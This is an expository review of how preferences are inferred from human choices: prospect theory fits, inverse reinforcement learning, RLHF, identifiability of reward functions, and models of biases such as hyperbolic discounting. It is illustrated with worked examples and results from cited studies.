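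The simple formulas therefore account for most of the predictive accuracy, and the curves the networks found look much like those theorists had drawn by hand. But the formulas score each gamble separately, whereas the value people place on a gamble depends on what else is on offer. Peterson and colleagues built a compromise model that mixes two value curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles, and it was right 84.2% of the time. Only one of its value curves clearly gives losses extra weight, so using a single λ of 2.25 for every choice is too simple.

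The setting of an experiment also matters. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained to predict choices in laboratory studies. Its predictions of the share of people choosing a gamble were typically off by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by about 17 on the online problems. Online participants' choices were closer to fifty-fifty, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues added random noise to the network's predictions and assumed that some participants were guessing, which closed more than half of the gap between the two sets of data.

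### Parameters that shift

Critics of the approach object that a preference worth writing into an agent should stay much the same from one task to the next. Tversky and Kahneman's own data cast doubt on whether attitudes to risk do. Students who avoided risk when a gain was likely were barely more likely than others to avoid it when a loss was unlikely. The average correlation was about 0.05, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that "there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking." Noise explains some of this weak correlation, since even answers to the same question on different days had a correlation of only 0.55. Prospect theory also allows a person's attitudes to gains and losses to differ. But the low correlation does mean that measuring how cautious someone is with one kind of gamble is a poor guide to how cautious they will be with others.

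A person may also need a different formula when their circumstances change. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that people who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible need one utility function when gains add up and another when each gamble multiplies their wealth. They tested this by giving people different kinds of gambles and estimating a separate function for each kind.

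Most of these measurements also come from gambles with stated odds. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* points out that people interview for jobs and cross the street without being told the odds.

Another problem is that each formula covers only one departure from rationality. None of the three would help with the woman at the doughnut shop if her trouble is temptation. That needs another formula, such as hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to rewards that are close at hand. Lu and colleagues combined envy, guilt and morality in one equation, but it leaves out loss aversion and time. Each new term adds a number to estimate, and people's choices are too noisy to estimate many numbers accurately at once.

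The formulas also may not describe preferences at all. Horton and colleagues discuss an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea in which people valued sets of boxes, some holding money. In one version they received the contents of a random box, and in another the average of all the boxes, which involved no risk. In both versions, people on the whole made the errors that prospect theory predicts, which suggests that the errors come from the difficulty of the calculation and not from feelings about risk. Other researchers think the participants misunderstood the instructions. If Oprea is right, an agent that treats probabilities as prospect theory does is copying people's mistakes in arithmetic.

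### What explicit numbers make possible

Defenders can reply that they at least know which numbers are in dispute. Lu and colleagues could see that their moral agent still had too much guilt because they had written down how much it should have. A designer can also change one number and leave the rest alone. If λ is 1, so that losses count no more than gains, the bet on 150 or −100 scores about 12 and the agent accepts it. This matters for an agent meant to help someone. The designer still has to decide whether one of the person's preferences is a mistake, but can then leave it out and keep the others.

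Explicit numbers can also be used to predict behavior in situations that nobody has observed yet. Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of envy and guilt that fitted the ultimatum game, then applied it to games in which four people decide how much to pay into a common fund. They predicted that almost nobody would contribute, and by the final round 73% of players contributed nothing. When players could pay to punish each other, the same numbers implied that about 61% of groups could sustain full cooperation, and in the experiment about 80% of players cooperated fully. Fehr and Schmidt call this rough evidence. They also report that their formula wrongly implies that people in dictator games give either nothing or half, when in one study 60% gave something in between. A curved penalty for being ahead would fix this but complicate the formula.

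Theory helps most when data are scarce. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin and colleagues (2019) trained a network first on artificial choices generated by a psychological model, then on a small set of human choices. Thomas and colleagues confirmed that a network trained only on the small set fitted its quirks and failed on other data.

However, published numbers describe groups, and an assistant serves one person. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to each participant, its mean squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way. Both adjustments required a record of that person's own choices.

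## Inferring preferences by assuming people choose almost rationally

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of a person's choices. The designer assumes the person usually picks what is best for them, with some random variation, and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

### The case for a reward function

Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. For example, a driver's policy has to specify a turn at every junction for every possible destination. If a town has 1,000 stretches of road, each a possible destination and each ending in three possible turns, the policy needs three million entries. A reward function needs only 3,000, because the reward for a turn is the same wherever the driver is going. A route planner can then work out which turns to take from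 those rewards and the destination.

A reward function may also remain valid when circumstances change, because people's preferences should change less than their behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this hope to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 Lucas pointed out that people adjust their decision rules when the government changes its policies, so a model that has learned only the old rules fails just when the government wants to use it.

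The third attraction is that an agent can do better than its teachers. Suppose a driver takes a wrong turn on one trip in ten. An agent that copies her perfectly will do so just as often, but one that has worked out where she wants to go can take the right route every time.

### From choices to rewards

Most IRL methods need a formula for how often people choose each option, given what they want. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir used in their 2007 paper:

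π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*b* × *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*b* × *Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. The sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The rationality parameter *b* (many papers write β, which is the discount factor here) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At *b* = 0 they choose at random, and when *b* is large they almost always choose the best action. Under this formula, the person often makes mistakes that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot.

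The designer proposes a reward function, computes the behaviour it predicts, compares this with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. For the woman at the doughnut shop, we can treat each lunch as a single choice, fix the value of a salad at 0, set *b* to 1, and start by guessing that a doughnut is also worth 0. The formula then predicts doughnuts on 50% of days. She buys them on 70%, so the guess is too low. If we add twice the difference to the guess each time, it rises to 0.40, then 0.60, then 0.71, and settles at 0.85, where the prediction matches the record.

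With only two options, algebra gives the answer directly:

value of doughnut − value of salad = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / *b* ≈ 0.85 / *b*.

If *b* is 2, the gap is 0.42 instead of 0.85. Both answers fit her lunches equally well, because the formula depends only on *b* multiplied by the gap. Observing more lunches would not help, so the designer has to assume a value for *b*.

This problem doesn't matter if the assistant only orders her lunch. Skalse and Abate prove that an assistant that assumes the wrong value of *b* still ranks every policy in the right order, provided the person really is Boltzmann-rational. But the assumed value matters when the assistant compares her wants with something measured separately. Suppose she is having lunch with a colleague who prefers salad by 0.6, and the assistant picks the place with the larger total for the two of them. It picks the doughnut shop if it assumes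 her *b* is 1, and the salad bar if it assumes 2.

For any positive *b*, the method assigns a higher value to whatever she chooses more often, so it cannot infer that she prefers salad. If she is giving in to temptation, it gets her preferences backwards, a problem that later sections discuss.

### Maximum entropy

When a task has many steps, designers usually describe each option by a few features, such as price or minutes of walking, and infer how much each feature matters. Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can do as well as an expert by matching the expert's total for each feature. But many policies have the same totals, so the designer still needs a way to choose among them.

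In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how evenly probabilities are spread. The highest-entropy policy adds no pattern beyond what the data require.

Suppose a man eats at three cafés, which are one, two and three minutes from his office, and we know only that he walks 1.5 minutes on average. He might split his visits evenly between the first two cafés, or go to the nearest on three days in four and the farthest on the fourth. Each of these patterns assumes, without evidence, that he never visits one of the cafés. The highest-entropy distribution with the same average gives the nearest café about 62% of his visits, the second 27% and the farthest 12%. These probabilities are proportional to exp(−0.83 × minutes), which is the Boltzmann formula with *b* = 1 and a reward of −0.83 for each minute of walking.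 Maximising entropy therefore gives both the formula and the weight on the feature.

The two approaches differ slightly in tasks with several steps. As Rawat and Rust explain, Ramachandran and Amir compute the value of an action as if the person will choose perfectly afterwards, while the maximum-entropy method allows for randomness in later choices too. The maximum-entropy algorithm predicts behaviour by working backwards from later states to find the value of each action, then forwards to find how often the person would reach each state. It raises the weight on any feature that appears more in the person's record than in the prediction. Each adjustment changes the predictions, so the algorithm must solve the planning problem again. This repeated planning is the main use of computing time in IRL, and much later work has tried to reduce it.

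### The same equations in economics

Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. John Rust built on Daniel McFadden's 1973 work and published a method in 1987 for inferring preferences from choices made over time. In these models of dynamic discrete choice, the reward for an action has two parts, *r*(*s*, *a*) + ε(*a*). The second part stands for everything the person knows and the researcher doesn't, such as a craving or an invitation from a friend. The person always picks the best action, but the choices look random to the researcher.

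If the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of each action is again proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / σ), where σ, the spread of the hidden parts, replaces 1/*b*. Rawat and Rust describe a 2010 version of maximum-entropy IRL as having nearly the same mathematical structure as these economic models.

Researchers who use the same formula disagree about what the randomness is. Take the woman's lunches with *b* and σ both equal to 1. If her salads are mistakes, each is worth 0.85 less to her than a doughnut, and an assistant that always orders a doughnut improves on her own choices by 0.25 per lunch. If economists are right that she has her reasons, she chooses salad on the days she prefers it. Her lunches are then worth ln(*e*^0.85 + 1) ≈ 1.20 on average when she chooses for herself, but only 0.85 when she always gets a doughnut,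 so the same assistant makes her worse off by 0.36 per lunch.

Rawat and Rust side with the economists on this point because they see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own policies. They also cite a third interpretation, from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which choices look random because finding out about the options takes effort.

Economists have also tested whether such models predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment. The model accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behaviour.

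### Judgements instead of actions

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce or describe in a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues noted that nobody knows what reward function would train a robot "to clean a table or scramble an egg." They showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and asked which was better. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach one of the robots to do a backflip.

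To turn comparisons into rewards, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians had introduced in 1952:

probability of preferring A to B = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and *b* = 1. If 70% of people prefer A, its reward is 0.85 higher than B's, the same difference as in the doughnut example. The designer now assumes that people judge almost rationally, and needs no theory of how they plan.

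Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the method to language models. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The company used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year, and RLHF became a standard step in training chatbots. Developers now combine it with other methods, such as using a program to check answers and rewarding the correct ones.

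Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons as two versions of one problem. In both cases, different reward functions can produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. For example, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor which answer is best, so this ambiguity is harmless if the reward is only used to pick the best answer. A more serious worry for chatbots is that raters may reward flattery, which a later section covers.

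### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL to real behaviour is in Google Maps. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, wanted the app to recommend the routes that travellers prefer, given how they trade off time, distance, road surface and so on. They trained on 110 million trips. Their reward function had 360 million parameters, including one for every link in the road network.

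They compared it with a system that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A recommendation counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. The share of correct recommendations rose from 43% to 50% for driving worldwide, and from about 45% to 56% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team could test in only some regions. The team reports these gains as relative improvements of 16% and 24%.

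A reward function was more practical than a policy here. The team could compute the reward of every link once, store the results and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every route.

The number of parameters mattered more than the choice of IRL algorithm. In nine test cities, Barnes and colleagues' method matched 46% of driving routes with a simple reward function and 50% with the largest one, while the hand-tuned system matched 43%. With the largest reward function, older IRL methods did almost as well as the new one. The best version assumed that drivers choose somewhat randomly over the next ten steps and then follow the best route to their destination. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many routes nearby and approximating the rest.

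It is less clear how many of the 360 million numbers represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the training gave it a large positive reward. This reward improved the recommendations by correcting for the map's error, but it did not measure what drivers enjoy. Reward functions that the team trained in one region also worked less well in others. Barnes and colleagues tried to filter out poor routes, but they acknowledge that some rewards will still not reflect travellers' true preferences.

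The accuracy figures measure how well the system predicts routes, which is a test of imitation. They don't show whether travellers were better off. The trips also came from people navigating with the app, so their routes probably reflect its earlier advice as well as their own tastes.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Now suppose the behavioural model is exactly right, the designer knows *b*, and the record of choices is endless. Many reward functions will still fit. Cao and colleagues worked out the full set for a person who follows the maximum-entropy model:

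*R*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*b*) ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − β E[*v*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and *v* can be any function that gives each state a number. A count of unknowns shows why. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function contains *n* × *k* numbers. The probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent facts. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state.

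Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described this kind of freedom in 1999 under the name of potential shaping. Give every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + βΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The change adds βΦ to the reward for entering a state and subtracts Φ from the reward one step later. Discounting multiplies the later amount by β, so the two cancel exactly. Every plan from the same starting point therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the person has no reason to act differently.

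Suppose the woman can walk down High Street to the doughnut shop or down Park Road to the salad bar. Her discount factor is 0.9. Two reward functions might explain what she does:

| Action | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk down High Street | 0 | 1.8 |
| Walk down Park Road | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a doughnut | 2 | 0 |
| Buy a salad | 1 | 1 |

Function A describes someone who likes doughnuts, while function B describes someone who likes High Street and gets nothing from the doughnut at the end of it. We get B from A by giving the doughnut shop a potential of 2. Going to the doughnut shop is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under A and 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 under B. Going to the salad bar is worth 0.9 under both. With *b* = 1, both functions predict that she will buy a doughnut on 71% of days, close to her actual record.

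Skalse and Abate prove that all the reward functions that fit the choices of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person rank every policy in the same order, in the environment where the person made those choices. So as long as that environment doesn't change, it makes no difference which of these functions an assistant uses. This guarantee fails for someone who chooses perfectly, because they never take the second-best option, so their choices don't show how it compares with the third-best.

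### When conditions change

The two functions make the same predictions under the old street plan, but different ones if the shops swap places. Under function A, the woman follows the doughnuts to Park Road and still buys one on 71% of days. Under function B, she usually stays on High Street, where the walk is worth 1.8 and the salad 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Park Road is now worth nothing to her, so she buys a doughnut on only 6% of days.

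The ambiguity would remain in another form if the bonus of 1.8 were attached to arriving at the doughnut shop instead of to High Street, so that it moved with the shop. The old record contains no walk down High Street that ends at a salad bar, so the reward for such a walk could be anything.

A change in how much the person cares about the future can cause the same problem. If the woman's discount factor falls to 0.5 and the shops stay where they were, A predicts doughnuts on 62% of days and B on 79%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried different pairs of discount factors for two experts in a toy task. For every pair, it found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

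Skalse and Abate show that after any change to where actions lead, however small, some pair of reward functions that both fit the old behaviour will rank the policies in exactly opposite orders. The same holds for almost any change in the discount factor. These are worst-case results over every mathematically possible reward function, including very strange ones, many of which designers can rule out.

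Economists often do so by fixing the reward of one action in each state. If we assume that walking down either street is worth 0, we can rule out function B. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which Peter Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get nothing from a story once they stop reading it. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions.

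Computer scientists have tried similar restrictions. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot in two ways, then disabled two of its legs. The version trained by imitation failed completely, while the version with an inferred reward function learned to crawl. Their guarantee requires that rewards depend only on the state and that each action has a predictable result. Few economic choices meet the first condition, because people usually care about what an action costs them.

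### Watching people in several environments

A more direct remedy is to watch the same person under different conditions. If we see the woman follow the doughnuts to Park Road, we can reject function B. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the whole reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. Observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough.

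It was hard to check whether the differences were sufficient until *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gave an exact test. The test uses a matrix that combines the discount factors with the probabilities of where each action leads in the two environments. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of states. A researcher who knows the probabilities can run the test before observing anyone's choices.

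Rolland and colleagues prove that some preferences stay hidden, however many environments there are, whenever the situation includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. The woman may love sunny days, but she gets the same weather whichever lunch she buys, so we can't infer that from her lunches. Usually this does no harm, since an assistant choosing her lunch can't control the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward function learned in two environments leads to the best policy in a third, even when the true reward remains unknown.

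Researchers can infer the reward faster if they can design the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who is free to choose any environment needs only a few to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. In practice, the choice of environments is limited and demonstrations are hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing from a fixed list. The method first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

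They tested it on simulated experts in small artificial worlds. In one test, the experts walked through mazes with three goals of different value. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the first stage did as well as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often picked mazes with no solution. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are worth the same.

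In another test, each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's highest regret in any new environment, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). In the first column, the training environments all differed to a similar degree. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied training | Unevenly varied training |
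|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments actively | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With only one training environment, IRL did worse than plain copying in both cases. It did better than copying in new conditions only when it was trained on the expert's behavior in several environments, as the theory of ambiguity would predict.

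The experts in these tests followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, and Villin and colleagues gave their method the correct rationality parameter. The mazes had only 49 squares. Real people are harder to study this way, although a driving simulator can easily change the road conditions. Researchers can't swap the shops on two streets to learn what one woman wants for lunch, so they usually have to wait for conditions to change by themselves. They must also assume that her preferences stay the same when conditions change. If taking a new route changes her tastes, combining her choices from before and after may produce a reward function that fits neither period.

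## Modelling people's mistakes to recover what they want

If a woman buys doughnuts out of temptation when she would rather avoid them, standard inverse reinforcement learning wrongly infers that she prefers to buy them. Some researchers still infer a reward function but change the model of behaviour to include systematic errors, such as temptation and false belief. They hold that people have wants which these errors obscure. Critics say this view presupposes a rational self hidden inside each person. A designer who models the errors correctly can infer what people want from their choices.

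### How temptation reverses a choice

A discount factor shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to the woman and a salad is worth 10 but arrives one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the salad is worth 9 to her when she is standing at the doughnut shop, so she prefers it. She also prefers it when she thinks about lunch three steps earlier, because the extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion. This is true of any fixed discount factor, so none can make her change her mind on the way.

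But people do change their minds. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Its curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. In the simplest version,

value now = value on arrival / (1 + delay).

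| Where she is | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the doughnut shop | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 2 = 5 |

She therefore sets out meaning to have the salad and buys the doughnut.

If we add Boltzmann noise with *b* = 0.85, the gap of 1 at the shop produces the observed rate of doughnut purchases, 70% of days. Under a noisy-rational model with the same *b*, those purchases imply that she values doughnuts 1 more than salads. Under hyperbolic discounting, they are consistent with her valuing salads 4 more than doughnuts. Her purchases at the shop can't show which model is right, but orders placed in advance could. If she likes doughnuts better, they should make up more than half of her orders however early she places them. The hyperbolic model predicts that she chooses doughnuts on only 40% of days when she orders three steps ahead.

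Her route is also evidence of what she wants, because some people foresee their own temptation. Evans and colleagues call a planner naive if it assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now, and sophisticated if it predicts its future choices correctly. A naive woman walks past the doughnut shop expecting to resist, while a sophisticated one knows she would give in. If a detour avoids the shop and adds one step, the salad is worth 10 / 6 ≈ 1.67 to the sophisticated woman at the start, more than the doughnut's 1.5, so she takes it. If the detour adds two steps, the salad is worth only 1.43, and she goes for the doughnut on purpose. A noisy-rational model has to treat the detour as a mistake, although it is good evidence that she wants the salad.

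### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues don't assume in advance that a person is tempted. They define a range of possible people, each with a particular set of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, rate of discounting, amount of noise and degree of foresight. A program computes how likely each of these people would be to take the walk it has observed, then applies Bayes' rule:

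P(person | walk) ∝ P(walk | person) × P(person).

The program assigns a probability to every combination of wants, beliefs and biases. When the walker sets off towards the vegetarian café and ends up eating doughnuts, it infers that he is either very erratic or naive. If he is naive, he must prefer the café, since he set off towards it, but only moderately, since he gave in to the doughnuts. In another story, he takes a long route to the café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. He may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

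In the most telling case, a walker eats doughnuts on two days and takes the long route to the café on a third. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. If the program does not allow for time inconsistency, it infers that he prefers doughnuts and attributes the café trip to noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people about the same stories. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split, but it shows that many people don't simply infer a preference from the most frequent choice. Another 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of his route. Another 71 people, who weren't given this background, explained the walks in their own words.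 Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three, although false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both the people and the program.

The comparison shows that the program reasons about simple stories roughly as people do. It can't show that the program or the people are right, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

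### When mistakes are informative

Checking such inferences on real people is difficult because nobody knows their true reward functions. Researchers could ask them, but would then have to make assumptions about the biases in their answers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people and chose their reward functions and biases.

The researchers started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of the reward now and the discounted value of what follows. They changed one part of it at a time to produce eight kinds of flawed planner. For example, some overestimated their control over events, some were too optimistic, and others planned only a few steps ahead. Each planner acted in 20 small random worlds, and a program that was given the planner's bias tried to infer which of 64 reward functions the planner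 had.

Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight biases, all except loss aversion, revealed the reward function better at some strength than perfect rationality did, though they had expected perfect rationality to be the most informative. A perfect planner often acts the same way under different reward functions, so its behaviour reveals little. If it prefers salad to doughnuts, it buys salad every day, whether the reward for salad is higher by 1 or by 100. A noisy planner sometimes buys doughnuts by mistake, but less often as the gap grows, so the number of doughnuts it buys reveals the size of the gap.

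A simulation of merging traffic gave the same result. Each driver had one of four reward functions and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The program's average log loss was 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.82 for five and 1.38 for seven, while guessing among the four reward functions would score 1.39. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50%, and 1.38 to about 25%. Far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, but short-sighted ones went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

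All this holds only if the program has a correct model of the bias. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its inferences were sometimes worse than the probabilities it started with, before it observed any behaviour. In one small world, a short-sighted walker went to a modest reward nearby because it could not plan far enough ahead to reach a larger one. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the program inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

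### Learning the biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. An assistant that attributes every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

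Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated a perfect planner and five biased ones in small mazes, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The biased planners were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and an overconfident and an underconfident planner, which misjudged where their moves would take them. A neural network took in a maze and its rewards and predicted the planner's moves. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards. The program then searched for the rewards that best explained the planner's moves in another 1,000 mazes. In a second version, no rewards were known, so the network started by learning to imitate a perfect planner. The program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

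The scores below show how much reward an agent would collect by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Planners without noise | Planners with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, planner learned with some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
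| Network, planner learned with no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choice | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner was the best approach overall. It helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, the planners most like the woman at the doughnut shop. For the naive discounter, the score rose from 77% under Boltzmann rationality to 98% with a learned planner and some known rewards. For planners without noise, learning the biases did no better than assuming perfect choice. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because even a biased planner usually ends up at the best square, and an agent that identifies that square will score well.

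They were disappointed by the overall results because the network is only an approximate planner. With a perfect planner to learn from, an exact calculation scored 98% and the learned network 87%. They conclude that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. The table supports their conclusion for planners without noise, but the exact calculation did badly with noisy ones.

The second version's score also fell to about 3% if the network did not begin by imitating a perfect planner. This is unsurprising, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that wants and biases can't be learned together without further assumptions. The second version assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

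### Errors that repeat

Boltzmann rationality models each mistake as independent of earlier ones, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a man can walk to work by route A or route B, and B is better by 1. With *b* = 1, the formula gives a 27% chance that he takes A each morning, even if he has taken it every day for a month.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the formula to whole policies instead:

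probability of a policy ∝ exp(*b* × value of the policy).

The person adopts one policy and keeps it, so each action is evidence of which policy it is. In the simplest case, where each policy is to take one route every morning, the chance that the man takes route A is 27% on the first morning and 100% once he has taken it. Laidlaw and Dragan allow policies to include some randomness, so their predictions change more gradually.

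Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, even though the new model needed only the rules, the goal and the player's earlier moves in a game of about three minutes. Boltzmann rationality failed partly because players stood still most of the time. It predicted better when those moments were left out, but still not as well as the other two models.

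This approach doesn't need a list of biases, because it covers any consistent habit that doesn't reduce the reward too much. However, Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the players' goal, which was to deliver soup. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover an unknown reward. They expect theirs to do better, but leave that test to later work. The test may be hard, because a man who takes route A every day may have a bad habit or may like the view.

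### Learners, partial knowledge and missing records

In the methods above, a person's way of choosing stays the same. But a new user of a film service may try several genres before learning that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning.

They prove that the answer depends on how she learns. Suppose an observer knows only that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice, but can't learn how much she likes anything else. If she watches only thrillers, she may love them or may like every genre equally. If she instead chooses with Boltzmann noise, using estimates of her own tastes that become accurate over time, the observer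 can recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant, from how often she picks each option. Her early, uninformed choices distort the estimate, but their effect fades. The guarantee is weaker for genres she rarely picks, and the observer has to know *b*.

Some people never learn everything relevant to their choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several such people who want the same thing. The designer specifies a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method rules out every reward function under which anyone would exceed their limit.

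In one test, simulated walkers crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each walker knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the top score under the inferred rewards. The shortfall was 0.389 with one walker and 0.043 with twenty. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high rewards to the places people visit most, and most walkers missed most of the shortcuts. Combining people works here because each lacks different knowledge, but it would help less if they all gave in to the same temptation. The designer must also know roughly how badly each person chooses, because too strict a limit on their mistakes can rule out the true reward function, while too loose a limit rules out very little.

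Sometimes the observer lacks information that the decision-maker has. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of their patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, an observer using standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

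Benac and colleagues assume the doctors are nearly always right and look for the smallest adjustment to the rewards for each patient that would make their decisions look optimal. A large adjustment suggests that much is missing from the records. In simulated navigation tasks with hidden information, the adjustments sorted the walks into the correct groups. On real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, standard IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjusted version matched 89%. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the adjustments needed were more than twice as large.

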